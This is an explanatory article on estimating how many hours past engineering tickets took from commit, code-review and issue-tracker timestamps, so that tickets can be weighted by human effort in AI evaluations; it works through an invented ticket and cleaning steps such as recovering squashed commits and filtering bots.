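# Estimating how long past engineering tickets took from commit, review and tracker timestamps

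## What the timestamps record and why AI evaluations need the hours

Software engineers, including those who build and train machine-learning models, split their work into tickets. A ticket is one item in an issue tracker, a program such as Jira where a team lists work to be done, like fixing a bug or setting up an experiment. Closed tickets are useful for evaluating AI systems because each one pairs a real request with a solution that a team accepted. An evaluator can give an AI system the request and the code as it stood before the work began, then check whether the system completes the task. Evaluators often want to weight each ticket by the hours an engineer spent on it, but few teams wrote those hours down. Their tools did record the date and time of most visible steps of the work, so evaluators usually estimate the hours from those timestamps.

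### The records and their timestamps

Most teams keep their code in Git, a version-control program that stores a project's files and their history. A Git commit saves a set of changes with a short message, the author's name and the time of saving. A commit saved at 15:10 may follow two minutes of typing or a whole morning of reading error logs, and its timestamp is the same either way.

Engineers on a team rarely commit straight to the shared main code. They work on a branch, a separate line of commits that doesn't affect the main code until the change is ready. Git keeps no shared record of when someone started a branch, so the first commit on it is usually the earliest trace of the work in the code history.

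When the change is ready for review, the engineer opens a pull request, a page on a hosting service such as GitHub that shows how the branch differs from the main code and proposes combining the two. The service records when the pull request was opened. In code review, a colleague reads the change, comments on it, and either asks for revisions or approves it. The service records when the reviewer submits each comment or approval, but not the time spent reading beforehand. It also records when the branch is merged into the main code.

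Each ticket has a status, such as To Do, In Progress or Done, and the issue tracker logs the time of each change. People usually change the status by hand and are casual about when they do it. An engineer may start work in the morning and move the ticket after lunch, or close it days late when the team tidies its board.

All of these timestamps mark moments, so none of them directly records hours of work. The only common record that does is the worklog, where engineers enter their hours in the tracker, and many teams never use it. AI companies are not obviously better placed. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes fourteen measures of how far AI has taken over AI research and development (AI R&D). One is how researchers divide their time, and the paper lists building the time-tracking software and dealing with the privacy concerns as work still to be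 done. Event records, by contrast, are plentiful. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) draws on 300 million of them from GitHub, Jira and Google Calendar, across 718 firms.

### An invented ticket and its true hours

The ticket below is invented so that its true hours are known. A team trains a model on several machines at once (a multi-node run). When the run stops and resumes, it loses its optimizer state, the running statistics the training program uses to set how far it adjusts the model at each step. Engineer A fixes the bug and engineer B reviews the fix.

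| Time | Event | Where the stamp sits |
|---|---|---|
| Mon 09:30 | Creation of the ticket | Tracker |
| Mon 14:00 | Status change to In Progress | Tracker |
| Mon 15:10 and 16:40 | Two commits by A | Git |
| Tue 11:00 | Commit by A | Git |
| Tue 11:20 | Opening of the pull request | Hosting service |
| Wed 10:00 | Review comment by B | Hosting service |
| Wed 14:30 and 15:00 | Two commits by A | Git |
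| Thu 16:00 | Approval by B | Hosting service |
| Thu 16:30 | Merge | Hosting service |
| Fri 12:00 | Closing of the ticket | Tracker |

On Monday A worked from 14:00 to 16:40 with a 20-minute interruption, or 2 h 20 min. On Tuesday A worked for 1 h 40 min before opening the pull request and spent another 30 min watching a test run. A worked from 13:20 to 15:00 on Wednesday (1 h 40 min) and for 15 min on Thursday, for a total of 6 h 25 min. B spent 35 min on the review, so the invented ticket took the two of them 7 hours.

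Those 7 hours are the effort, meaning the time people spent working on the ticket. Elapsed time is the calendar time between two recorded events, including nights, waiting and everyone's other work. The invented ticket has an elapsed time of 98 h 30 min from creation to closing, about fourteen times the effort. For a single stretch of work, though, the elapsed time between recorded events can be shorter than the effort. A worked for up to 70 minutes before Monday's first commit, depending on how much of the interruption fell in that stretch, and Thursday's 15 minutes of work produced no commit.

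A's effort also differs from the team's. If the AI system would do A's work while a person still reviewed the result, the relevant figure is A's 6 h 25 min. If the question is how much staff time the ticket took, the answer is 7 hours. The difference here is about 8%, which is small beside the other uncertainties, but some changes take longer to review than to write. Reviewers' share of the work may also be growing. Chen and Stratton found that after firms adopted AI agents, review times rose, a larger share of code updates needed revision and reviews drew more comments. Longer review times can mean more waiting as well as more reading, so these findings don't establish how many extra hours reviewers put in, but they make it unwise to assume that the reviewer's share is negligible on recent tickets.

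### Why evaluators weight tickets by hours

SWE-bench, the best-known test of this kind, does not use hours. Released in 2023, it takes its problems from resolved GitHub issues in 12 open-source Python projects and pairs each with the pull request that fixed it. An AI system solves a problem if its change passes automated tests that fail on the old code and pass once the issue is fixed. The score is the share of problems solved. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* explains that the company stopped reporting results on that version of the benchmark because scores increasingly reflected how much of the material a model had seen in training.

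A company's own tickets are less exposed to that problem and closer to what one wants to know. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) suggests that AI developers report the fraction of software engineering tasks in their actual codebase that a model can solve. It acknowledges in a footnote that deciding how to count and weight the tasks is not trivial.

Tickets differ so much in size that counting each one once gives odd results. Anthropic's study *Estimating productivity gains* gives the example of a developer who completes ten pull requests in a day with AI help, nine of them minor documentation updates and one a critical infrastructure change. The count of ten is a poor measure of that day's work.

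Lines of code are easy to count but are a poor substitute for hours. Cognition's *Estimating the Productivity of an Autonomous AI Software Engineer* (2026) points out that a mechanical rewrite can change thousands of lines in an afternoon, while a two-line fix can take hours of investigation. Cognition sells Devin, an AI software engineer, so it has an interest in how people measure Devin's output, but it did test this claim. Across 129 Devin sessions, lines changed explained only 27% of the variation (on a logarithmic scale) in users' estimates of the hours a person would have needed.

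Hours are also useful for tracking the automation of AI research. Chan and colleagues argue that automating AI R&D could speed up AI progress and change how well people can oversee it. They add that benchmark scores may show that automation is getting closer without showing how far off it is. Human working time is at least a unit in which that distance could be expressed. Developers already describe their goals in this unit. OpenAI says it has reached its target of an automated research intern, a system whose range includes well-defined work that would take a skilled researcher several days, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*.

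The time-weighted score puts the hours into a formula:

S = Σ wᵢpᵢ / Σ wᵢ

Here wᵢ is the effort on ticket i in hours, and pᵢ is the AI system's success on it: 1 if it completes the ticket, 0 if it fails, or the share of successful runs if the evaluator runs the ticket several times. S is the share of the set's engineer hours that lies in tickets the AI system can complete. Suppose a set holds the invented ticket and nine documentation updates of half an hour each, 11.5 hours altogether. A system that completes only the nine updates has solved 90% of the tickets, but its S is 4.5 / 11.5, or 39%. A system that completes only the invented ticket has solved 10% of the tickets and has an S of 61%.

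Weighting scores by human hours can change which system looks best. In *OmegaUse-OfficeVal*, Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested five AI models on 100 office tasks, such as preparing documents and spreadsheets, and timed people doing the same tasks. GLM-5.2 had the highest average score, 17.91 out of 100, just ahead of Qwen3.7-Plus on 17.51. When each task's score was multiplied by its human hours, Qwen3.7-Plus came first and GLM-5.2 fell to fourth. Zhou and colleagues sum these products without dividing by total hours. Dividing by the roughly 232 hours in the set gives an S of about 15% for Qwen3.7-Plus and 13% for GLM-5.2. Both figures are below the plain averages because longer tasks tended to get lower scores. These are office tasks with measured times, so the results don't show how large the effect would be on engineering tickets.

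An S of 39% does not mean that the AI system would save 39% of the engineers' time, because somebody still has to describe the task and check the result. Hours also don't measure value. Cognition notes that an hour on a critical production bug counts the same as an hour on a project that the company later cancels. The hours also depend on who does the work. According to Cognition, someone who knows a codebase well may finish in minutes what would take a newcomer a day, so wᵢ describes a ticket and a person together. The hours that the team spent, including slow days, are arguably the right ones for scoring the work it really did, while a typical engineer's hours would be better for scoring how hard the tickets are.

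Human hours have a second use in AI evaluation. *Estimating time spent on work tasks* (2026) distinguishes time as a weight on tasks from time as an axis along which to measure AI capability. The time horizon, which METR developed, is a measure of the second kind. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, describes it as the human completion time of software tasks that an AI system solves with 50% probability. Cotra, writing from METR in March 2026 in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, estimates a horizon of about 12 hours for Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. By that estimate, a 7-hour ticket was probably already within reach, although a horizon is an average over many tasks and does not predict the result on any single one. Models have since improved rapidly, according to *AI R&D-relevant model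 capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026).

Fithian's reanalysis of 228 METR tasks also shows that hours are an uneven measure of difficulty. Tasks barely get harder for AI systems between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The human times are also uncertain. Cotra notes that METR's long tasks have guessed times more often than its short ones do. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculates that a systematic error the size of the spread between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

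### Three stand-ins for the missing hours

The simplest substitute for effort is the time elapsed between two timestamps. It can be calculated for almost any ticket, but on the invented ticket the longest such interval is fourteen times the effort.

Another substitute is to group commits that one person makes close together into sessions of continuous work. Other records of activity can also show when someone was working. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) applies this idea to the AI coding assistant logs of seven staff members, and counts every ten-minute window in which a person typed at least one message.

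The remaining option is to get an estimate of the hours from the engineer who did the work, a colleague, or a language model that reads the ticket. METR tested a model on 34 pieces of work that staff had also estimated. The model's estimates were typically within a factor of 2 to 3 of the staff's, and more often above than below. Cognition's estimator came within a factor of 2 about half the time on 233 sessions. Both tests compared a model's estimates with people's estimates, not measured hours, so they don't show how close either comes to the actual time.

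Anthropic compared time estimates with tracked hours for 1,000 Jira tickets from open-source projects. The developers' own estimates, made before the work, correlated at 0.67 with tracked time on a logarithmic scale. Claude Sonnet 4.5, since superseded, reached 0.46 from the title and description alone. It overestimated short tickets and underestimated long ones, so weights based on its estimates would make the tickets look more alike in size than they were.

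## Preparing the records: links, dates, squashed commits and bots

The invented ticket has five commits under one name, all linked to the right ticket and with correct times. Real records are rarely this clean, and their faults cause errors in any estimate made by adding up the gaps between commits. Six cleaning steps correct most of these faults.

| Step | Fault | How it shows in the data |
|---|---|---|
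| 1. Link tickets to code | Commits with no ticket or the wrong one | Closed tickets without commits; messages without a ticket key |
| 2. Choose the date | Rewriting a branch resets one of the two dates; some clocks are wrong | Many commits in the same minute; commits older than the one they build on |
| 3. Recover squashed commits | One commit stands for a whole pull request | Main-branch commits that all carry merge times |
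| 4. Drop commits that took no effort | Empty, duplicate, automated and bulk commits | No changed lines; the same change twice; activity at all hours; thousands of lines at once |
| 5. Merge identities, align time zones | One person has several names; tools use different zones | Similar names that never overlap; work that seems to happen at night |
| 6. Check ticket statuses | Late, skipped or bulk updates | Commits before In Progress; jumps from To Do to Done; dozens of changes in one minute |

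### Linking tickets to code

Git has no built-in link between a commit and a ticket. By convention, engineers type the ticket's key, such as OPT-214, into the commit message, branch name or pull request title, and a script matches the text. *Think Harder and Don't Overlook Your Options* (2026) notes that engineers forget to do this or do it inconsistently.

*Traceability in the Wild* (2018) reports how often links between tickets and commits were missing in six open-source projects. In Derby, a database, 48% of bug tickets (1,272 of 2,638) had no linked commit. The share ranged from 32% to 52% across the six projects, though some of the unlinked tickets may have needed no code change. Some commits also had no linked ticket, about 15% in Derby and 76% in Maven, a build tool.

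Missing links shrink the sample and also bias it towards large tickets. Suppose engineers remember to include the ticket key in each commit with probability q, independently. A ticket with k commits then keeps at least one link with probability 1 − (1 − q)ᵏ. At q = 0.5, half of the one-commit tickets drop out of the set but only 3% of the five-commit tickets do, and the five-commit tickets that stay lose about half of their commits. The set then has too many large tickets, and their estimated hours are too low. In practice, forgetting is probably not independent. Some engineers always write the key and others never do, which biases the set towards tickets handled by the careful ones.

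Matching commits to tickets can also produce wrong links. *Problems with SZZ and Features* (2019) tested SZZ, a standard method for tracing bugs to commits, on Apache projects against 18,721 validated links. SZZ found a median of 85.4% of the correct links, which roughly agrees with an earlier finding, cited in *Evaluating SZZ Implementations* (2023), that it misses about a fifth of bug-fixing commits. It also added false links, 430% extra in one project, usually because "#1234" in a commit message can mean pull request 1234 rather than ticket 1234. Matching the full ticket key, including its project prefix, avoids most of these errors.

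The best remedy for forgotten keys is to link whole pull requests to tickets. If the key is in the title or branch name, every commit in the pull request inherits it, so the invented ticket needs the key once instead of five times. For tickets that still have no code, researchers have built tools that compare the text of tickets and commits, lately with language models. *Back to the Basics* (2025) points out that several studies searched only a 7-day window, while about 97% of fix commits came within a year of the ticket's creation. But a year-long window contains far more wrong candidates, and many published tests used equal numbers of true and false links, so their accuracy figures are probably too optimistic. Someone should confirm each recovered link by hand, and leaving a ticket out is usually better than giving it another ticket's hours.

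### Choosing the author date

Git stores two dates in every commit. The author date is when someone first made the commit, and the committer date is, in effect, when someone last modified it. The two are usually identical, but amending, rebasing and cherry-picking set a new committer date and by default keep the author date. Amending replaces the latest commit with a corrected version, rebasing re-applies a branch's commits on top of newer code, and cherry-picking copies a commit to another branch.

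If A had rebased the invented ticket's branch on Thursday at 16:10, all five committer dates would be Thursday 16:10, but the author dates would still show work on Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday. *Using git-filter-repo to set commit dates to author dates* (Willison, 2023) describes this happening to a branch of more than 60 commits. GitHub then displayed the commits as if they were all written at the same time.

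Published advice on which date to use is mixed. Flint, Chauhan and Dyer (2022), in *Pitfalls and Guidelines for Using Time-Based Git Data*, recommend the committer date for most research, because it should never run backwards along a branch, which makes faults easy to spot. They add that studies of code review may need more complicated techniques where teams rebase heavily. Stenzel (2026), in the master's thesis *Estimating Software Contribution Time from Git and GitHub Metadata*, reads an earlier paper by Flint, Chauhan and Dyer as preferring the author date where teams rewrite history, and uses that date. The author date seems right for estimating effort, because the aim is to know when someone worked, and the committer date of a rebased commit only gives the time of the rebase.

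The author date can also mislead, because it stays at the time of the first version when an engineer amends a commit. If A had amended the 15:10 commit at 16:40 instead of making a new one, only the committer date would show the last hour and a half of Monday. Both dates are therefore worth keeping, with a later committer date treated as a second sign of activity unless a whole series of commits shares it. In projects that exchange code by email, the author date can be the time the email was sent, according to *The Sound of Silence* (2020).

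People can also overwrite the author date. Rapaport, Pautet and colleagues (2025), in *Altered Histories in Version Control System Repositories*, compared successive snapshots of 111 million public repositories and found rewritten history in 1.22 million, about 1.1%. In 1.16 million of the rewritten commits, the files stayed identical and only the descriptive fields changed. The author date changed in 66% of these and the committer date in 74%. Snapshots only catch rewrites of commits that were already public, so the 1.1% leaves out the many rewrites engineers make before then. Pull-request branches were the most common place for public rewrites, with 38% of the total.

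Some timestamps are simply wrong. Flint, Chauhan and Dyer (2021), in *Escaping the Time Pit*, searched a large collection of Java projects on GitHub. They found 26,252 commits with a date earlier than that of the commit they build on, 4,735 with impossibly old dates and 11 with dates in the future. Their 2022 paper removed duplicate commits and added two more languages:

| Projects | Commits | Earlier than the commit they build on | Before November 1990 | In the future |
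|---|---|---|---|---|
| Java | 23.2 million | 13,599 | 3,612 | 11 |
| Kotlin | 11.0 million | 2,635 | 6 | 0 |
| Python | 5.4 million | 12,275 | 20 | 4 |

Python has the worst rate, at about one commit in 440. These counts are minimums, because the test misses some faults. For example, a laptop clock that runs three hours slow all year still produces commits in the right order. Just 20 repositories accounted for 59% of the bad commits, so a company's own repository may be nearly clean or badly affected. Many of the faults came from tools that convert or synchronize repositories. For commits in the wrong order, the median discrepancy was about 8 hours in Java, 3 in Kotlin and 11 in Python. Flint and colleagues suspect wrong time zones, but call this speculation.

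Their simplest filter, discarding everything before 2014, removes about 98% of the bad commits but doesn't help with recent tickets. For those, an evaluator can flag commits dated earlier than the commit they build on, and compare commit dates with the hosting service's own times, which don't depend on the clock of a user's machine. Edits made on GitHub's website are useful because GitHub's server dates them. In one example, a commit from a user's machine was dated 6:39 PM and the website edit on top of it 5:56 PM, so the machine's clock or time zone was evidently wrong.

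### Recovering squashed commits

Many teams squash a pull request when they merge it, so the hosting service combines its commits into a single new one on the main branch. If the team had squashed the invented ticket, the main branch would show one commit at Thursday 16:30 and none of the five that A made. A method that measures gaps between commits would have nothing to measure. DX warns of this in the documentation for its *GitHub Pull Request Time Estimation Algorithm*, which assigns 15 minutes to a pull request with a single commit, whereas the invented ticket took 7 hours.

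Stenzel tries to recover the original commits, which is difficult because GitHub offers three ways to merge and doesn't directly record which one the team used. An ordinary merge leaves the original commits in place, a rebase merge puts copies of them on the main branch, and a squash merge replaces them with one commit.

Stenzel's program tells these apart using two hashes per commit. Git gives every commit a hash, a string computed from its files, message, dates and preceding commits, so changing any of these changes the hash. The program computes a second hash only from the list of changes that Git prints for the commit. For each closed pull request whose merge commit is on the main branch, it gets the original commits from GitHub and looks for both of their hashes on the main branch.

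| Merge method | Original commit hashes on main | Change hashes on main | What the program does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary merge | All | All | Keeps the commits |
| Rebase | None | All | Keeps the copies |
| Squash | None | Not all | Removes the squashed commit and adds the originals |

If only some of the commit hashes are on the main branch, the program leaves the pull request alone. A squashed pull request with a single commit looks just like a rebase, and Stenzel disregards this case because there are no combined commits to separate. But GitHub gives the squashed copy the merge time as its author date, so the time the work was done is lost.

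The change hash can also change when a commit is rebased. It is computed from the output of Git's diff-tree command, which lists identifiers for each changed file or folder before and after the commit. If a colleague edited the same folder in the meantime, the rebased copy gets a different hash, and the program misclassifies the rebase as a squash. Git's patch-id command should be more reliable because it hashes the changed lines themselves.

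The procedure stops working once the team has deleted its branches. GitHub can still list the hashes of the original commits, but the program needs the commits themselves, from a local copy of the repository, to compute their change hashes and read their dates. A copy made after the branch is deleted doesn't normally contain the original commits. For this reason, the program recovered no commits from Porsche Design System, the larger of Stenzel's two test repositories, and used the main branch instead.

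The original commits behind a squashed pull request may still be recoverable. GitHub keeps a reference to the last state of each pull request, named in the form pull/number/head, but an ordinary clone leaves these references out. Fetching them is worth trying before giving up on a squashed history, though it won't bring back commits that an engineer combined before pushing the branch.

### Removing commits that took no effort

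Some commits contain no change, including many merge commits. Others repeat a change already in the data, often because someone cherry-picked a fix into an older release. Stenzel uses the change hash to remove both, dropping a commit if its hash is empty or has appeared before. In Porsche Design System, this removed 6,146 of 40,656 commits, or 15%. Among duplicates, the commit with the earliest author date is the one to keep.

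In machine-learning repositories, engineers sometimes push an empty commit to restart an automated test or a training job. The commit contains no work, but it shows that somebody was at the keyboard at that moment, so it can stay in the record as a sign of activity.

Bots are programs that commit on their own, for instance to update a project's outside libraries. Stenzel's program does not detect them, and the thesis warns that they may still distort the estimates in repositories with a lot of automation. Many are easy to find because GitHub marks the accounts of automated apps with the suffix "[bot]", and the branches of Renovate, a popular update bot, start with "renovate/". A bot that uses an ordinary account can usually be recognized because it commits at fixed times or through the night. Commits by AI agents are harder to identify because they often carry a person's name, and they need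 separate treatment.

Bulk changes, such as renaming a function across the whole codebase, are real commits whose size is a poor guide to the time they took. They distort estimates most when a method converts changed lines into minutes. Stenzel excludes a commit from that calculation if its line count is more than four standard deviations from the mean. One huge commit inflates the standard deviation as well as the mean, so the filter is weak in small samples, and with 17 commits or fewer it can never exclude any. A cut-off based on the median or percentiles would be safer.

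### One name and one clock per person

Git takes the author's name and email address from the settings of the machine that made the commit. An engineer with a laptop, a cloud machine and a GitHub account can easily be recorded as three people. Edits made on the website often carry a "noreply" address. Stenzel names split identities as a limitation because they also split a person's sequence of commits. If A had made Wednesday's 14:30 commit on a laptop and the 15:00 one on the website, a program could attribute them to two people and miss the half hour between them.

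One engineer may appear in the records under several names or email addresses. A company can usually merge these identities using its staff directory, but if the data is to be anonymous, it has to merge them before anonymizing. Stenzel's system, for example, replaces names and email addresses with hashes early on, for privacy, and two spellings of one name produce two unrelated hashes.

Pair programming causes the reverse problem, with two people behind one commit. Git commit messages can name co-authors, and Stenzel gives each co-author the time implied by their own commit history, capped at the main author's time. If the main author has 2 hours and two co-authors' histories imply 1 and 3 hours, the co-authors get 1 and 2 hours. This seems a reasonable rule for team effort, though it depends on people listing their co-authors.

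Git also records the machine's time zone with each commit, while exports from trackers and hosting services often use Coordinated Universal Time (UTC). Mixing local times with UTC shifts events by hours. If A works two hours ahead of UTC, the invented ticket's move to In Progress at 14:00 appears as 12:00 in the export, and the 70 minutes before the first commit become 3 hours 10 minutes. All timestamps should be in one time zone before anyone calculates a gap.

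Local time is still needed to decide which hours were night. A commit at 14:00 UTC falls in the working day in London but at 23:00 in Tokyo. Stenzel therefore counts 22:00 to 07:00 in each commit's time zone as night. This can go wrong for engineers who commit from cloud machines, which is common in machine learning, because those machines often run on UTC wherever the engineer is. If an engineer's commits switch between UTC and another zone, the other zone is probably the correct one.

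### Checking the ticket statuses

Timestamps from hand-set ticket statuses are the least dependable in the record, and little published research measures how often they are wrong. Flint and colleagues left the study of dates in issue reports to future work, and research on Apache's public Jira data has concentrated on links. Some indirect evidence indicates that teams maintain their trackers carelessly. *Evaluating SZZ Implementations* cites a finding that half of the commits SZZ identified as bug fixes were misidentified because people had labelled other work, such as improvements, as bugs. An evaluator who selects tickets by type inherits that error, and a team that is careless with labels is probably no more careful with dates.

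Without published error rates, the evaluator has to measure them in the team's own data, which is fairly easy with the cleaned commits. A ticket was marked In Progress late if its first commit came before that move. It skipped a status if it went straight from To Do to Done. In a bulk update, one person moves many tickets within a minute or two, typically at the end of a planning cycle. The evaluator can use the share of tickets with each fault to judge whether In Progress is usable as a start time at all.

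The closing time is usually easier to replace. For tickets that end in a code change, the merge is a better end point. The invented ticket closed on Friday at 12:00, 19 and a half hours after the merge, and nobody worked on it in between. For tickets that end in something else, such as a report on an experiment, the only record of the end is the status change. If that change was part of a bulk update, the evaluator should mark the end date as unknown.

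### What cleaning changed in two repositories

Stenzel started from an existing formula that assigns time to each commit based on the gap since the author's previous commit, and compared estimates before and after cleaning the records of two repositories. These were Porsche Design System and the smaller GitHub Actions Runner, which still had enough of its old branches to recover squashed commits.

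| | Porsche, before | Porsche, after | Runner, before | Runner, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commits | 40,656 | 34,510 | 1,513 | 1,635 |
| Median per commit (min) | 10.8 | 11.6 | 60.3 | 38.2 |
| Standard deviation (min) | 114 | 61 | 227 | 56 |
| Longest commit (min) | 15,216 | 2,447 | 8,538 | 450 |
| Total (hours) | 25,910 | 19,773 | 1,549 | 1,050 |

The totals fell by 24% and 32%, and the extreme values shrank sharply. The Porsche median barely changed, but the Runner median fell by more than a third. Stenzel takes the Runner drop as a sign that recovering squashed commits can matter a lot.

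That reading is doubtful. When a commit has no recent predecessor, the formula gives it a fixed number of minutes plus 0.0427 minutes per changed line. The thesis gives the fixed part as 258.58 minutes, but the code of the uncleaned version uses 60. A commit that changes seven lines then gets 60.3 minutes, which is the Runner median, so the typical estimate in that repository was a default value. The cleaned version fits the default to each repository's data, and recovery added only 157 commits to the Runner set. Most of the drop from 60.3 to 38.2 minutes therefore probably comes from the new default.

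Stenzel acknowledges that neither repository had any record of true hours, so the comparison shows that the estimates became more stable, but not that they became more accurate. The thesis also counts how often an estimate exceeded a plausibility limit of ten hours per elapsed day (125% of an eight-hour day). The count for Porsche fell from 66 to 50. This drop doesn't show better accuracy either, because a useless method that gave every commit ten minutes would never exceed the limit.

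## Elapsed intervals: ticket duration, open-to-merge time and review latency

When the records are clean, the quickest way to estimate how long a ticket took is to subtract one timestamp from another. This gives elapsed time, and how much it differs from the effort spent depends heavily on which two events the evaluator picks.

### Five intervals on the invented ticket

| Interval | Start and end | Length | Ratio to the 7 h of effort |
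|---|---|---|---|
| Ticket duration | Creation to closing | 98 h 30 min | 14.1 |
| In Progress to merge | Mon 14:00 to Thu 16:30 | 74 h 30 min | 10.6 |
| First commit to merge | Mon 15:10 to Thu 16:30 | 73 h 20 min | 10.5 |
| Open to merge | Tue 11:20 to Thu 16:30 | 53 h 10 min | 7.6 |
| In Progress to merge, working hours only | The same events, counting 09:00 to 17:00 | 26 h 30 min | 3.8 |

Starting at In Progress leaves out the hours before anyone picked the ticket up, and ending at the merge leaves out the delay before the ticket was closed on Friday. Counting only working hours removes the nights and shortens the interval more than any other step, but the remaining time is still nearly four times the effort.

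The open-to-merge interval also starts too late. A did 4 hours of the work before opening the pull request, so the 53 h 10 min include at most 3 of the ticket's 7 hours. If an engineer works on a branch for a week and merges it ten minutes after opening the pull request, the interval is ten minutes.

*What's DAT?* (Beller, Park and colleagues, 2025) reports that Meta stopped measuring the elapsed time from the start of coding to release, partly because it mixed active work with technical release time and counted overlapping work twice.

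### Splitting open-to-merge time by whose turn it is

The evaluator can use review events to divide the open-to-merge interval into stages, after removing bot events and sorting the rest by time. The change waits for a reviewer from its opening until someone other than the author reviews or comments. A review that requests changes starts the author's turn, which ends with the last commit or reply before the next review. The time from approval to merge is merge delay.

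| Period on the invented ticket | Whose turn | Elapsed | Working hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tue 11:20 (opening) to Wed 10:00 (comment) | Reviewer | 22 h 40 min | 6 h 40 min |
| Wed 10:00 to Wed 15:00 (last commit) | Author | 5 h | 5 h |
| Wed 15:00 to Thu 16:00 (approval) | Reviewer | 25 h | 9 h |
| Thu 16:00 to Thu 16:30 (merge) | Merge delay | 30 min | 30 min |

The review latency is the sum of the two reviewer periods, 47 h 40 min, or 90% of the open-to-merge interval. B's 35 minutes of reading fall somewhere within that latency.

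The split also improves the best interval in the first table. Subtracting the reviewer's 15 h 40 min from the 26 h 30 min of working time leaves 10 h 50 min, about 1.7 times A's own effort of 6 h 25 min. The invented ticket makes the method look more accurate than it would if A had been busier. For an engineer with three open tickets, the same 10 h 50 min could be counted on each of them.

GitHub lets engineers open a pull request as a draft before they want a review, so timing should start when they mark it ready. A commit date records when the author saved the work, but the reviewer can't see it until the author pushes it, so the push time is a better end to the author's turn if the logs contain it. On teams that require two approvals, the merge delay begins at the second.

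The review record may not include an approval. *Mining Code Review Data to Understand Waiting Times Between Acceptance and Merging* (2022) looked at 100 random GitHub projects and found only 4 that used the site's formal review workflow, and those used it inconsistently. The study therefore took its data from Gerrit and Phabricator, two review tools that log the first response, the acceptance and the merge. A company that requires approval before merging should have the timestamps it needs to measure these intervals. Teams that don't record approvals can't separate the final wait for approval from the delay between approval and merge.

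Bots cause the largest errors. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) covers 248,641 AI-written pull requests that received an AI review. The first AI review arrived a median of 1.2 minutes after opening when the authoring and reviewing tools were different products, and 4.7 minutes when they were the same product. If such a tool had commented on the invented ticket at 11:25 on Tuesday, a script that didn't recognize the bot would record a 5-minute wait for the first review and then an author's turn of 27 h 35 min, even though A was waiting for B for most of that time.

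He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) had to separate bots from human reviewers in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, a study of 196,212 pull requests at one software company. They identified bots by account names, email patterns and behavior such as templated text, and checked the doubtful cases by hand. Bots accounted for about 38% of the review records and about half of the comments. The study then divided the time from first commit to merge into three phases. On the invented ticket, these would be coding (first commit to opening, 20 h 10 min), pickup (opening to first human review, 22 h 40 min) and review lead (first human review to merge, 30 h 30 min). These phases are easier to compute than turns because they need only four timestamps, but the review lead combines A's 5-hour turn with 25 hours of waiting for B.

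### How long reviews take, and what makes them slow

The largest study here is by Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2021). *Pull Request Latency Explained* uses 3,347,937 pull requests from 11,230 GitHub projects, with data up to June 2019, and measures the time until each one closed. The median depended strongly on whether anybody commented and on whether the author closed the pull request personally:

| Median time until closing | Author closed it | Someone else closed it |
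|---|---|---|
| No comments | 30 min | 5 h 11 min |
| Comments | 22 h 28 min | 48 h 1 min |

The invented ticket belongs in the bottom right cell, and its 53 h 10 min is close to the median there. The median in the top left cell is 96 times smaller. Some of that difference surely comes from the size of the changes, since people merge trivial fixes without discussion, but typical effort is very unlikely to differ by that much.

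Zhang and colleagues also fitted regression models to find which factors were associated with longer times. Among the factors known when a pull request opens, the length of its description accounted for 46% of the explained variance and the number of changed lines for 20%. Both roughly indicate the size of the work, so the interval carries some information about effort. The next three were the author's record of earlier pull requests in the project (9%), how recently the most active reviewers had been active (7%) and the number of other open pull requests (6.5%). The last two describe the queue and are unrelated to the ticket.

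For pull requests with comments, the time to first response accounted for 59% of the explained variance in total time, and the number of comments for 31%. The 59% is partly due to arithmetic, because the total includes the wait for a first response. Including that wait also makes it hard to infer effort from the total.

Automated tests add another delay. For pull requests that ran them, test duration accounted for 18% of the explained variance, and whether the tests passed accounted for 10%. The effect is probably larger for machine-learning teams whose tests include a short training run.

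### Review queues since AI tools spread

These figures predate AI coding agents, which have changed review queues. *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (2026) cites GitHub as reporting that agents were opening more than 17 million pull requests a month in June 2026. It also cites Faros AI, a developer analytics vendor, which compared each organization's periods of lowest and highest AI adoption across 22,000 developers. When adoption was highest, median time in review was 441.5% higher, or about 5.4 times as long, and 31.3% more pull requests were merged without any review. The size of the increase is doubtful, because Faros AI has a commercial interest in such findings and a comparison of two periods can't separate the effect of AI from other changes between them.

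At the company that He and colleagues studied, the chief technology officer asked engineers in June 2025 to double the number of merged pull requests with the help of AI. By April 2026 the number of pull requests was 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers was only 1.5 times as high, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. He and colleagues compared AI-written pull requests with others by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. After the announcement, the AI-written ones waited about 15% longer for a first human review and took about 20% longer from that review to merging or closing.

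The overall trend in merge time can mislead when the share of pull requests reviewed by people changes. The 90th percentile of the time from first commit to merge rose to about 66 hours during 2025 and then fell. Among pull requests that received a written comment from a human reviewer, the same percentile peaked near 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026, compared with about 63 before the rise. The overall figure fell because more changes merged without human review. The share of pull requests with any human review dropped from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated review rose from about 19% to about 84%.

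At a company like this one, tickets from 2024 and 2026 would therefore have different intervals for the same amount of work, and the 2026 interval would be longer or shorter depending on whether a person had reviewed the change.

Public projects show a different pattern. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that agents' pull requests had a lower median time to merge than people's in every month it observed. *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (2025) reports that pull requests by OpenAI's Codex closed about ten times faster than human ones, but adds that it's unclear how much real scrutiny they received. In *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026), the difference in time to merge was statistically significant but negligible. *3100 Opinions* also found that agents' pull requests were more likely to get no review, which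 probably explains some of the speed. The results of He and colleagues seem a better guide to a company's own tickets because they come from private repositories and control for author, month and size, although they cover only one company.

### Elapsed time against logged hours

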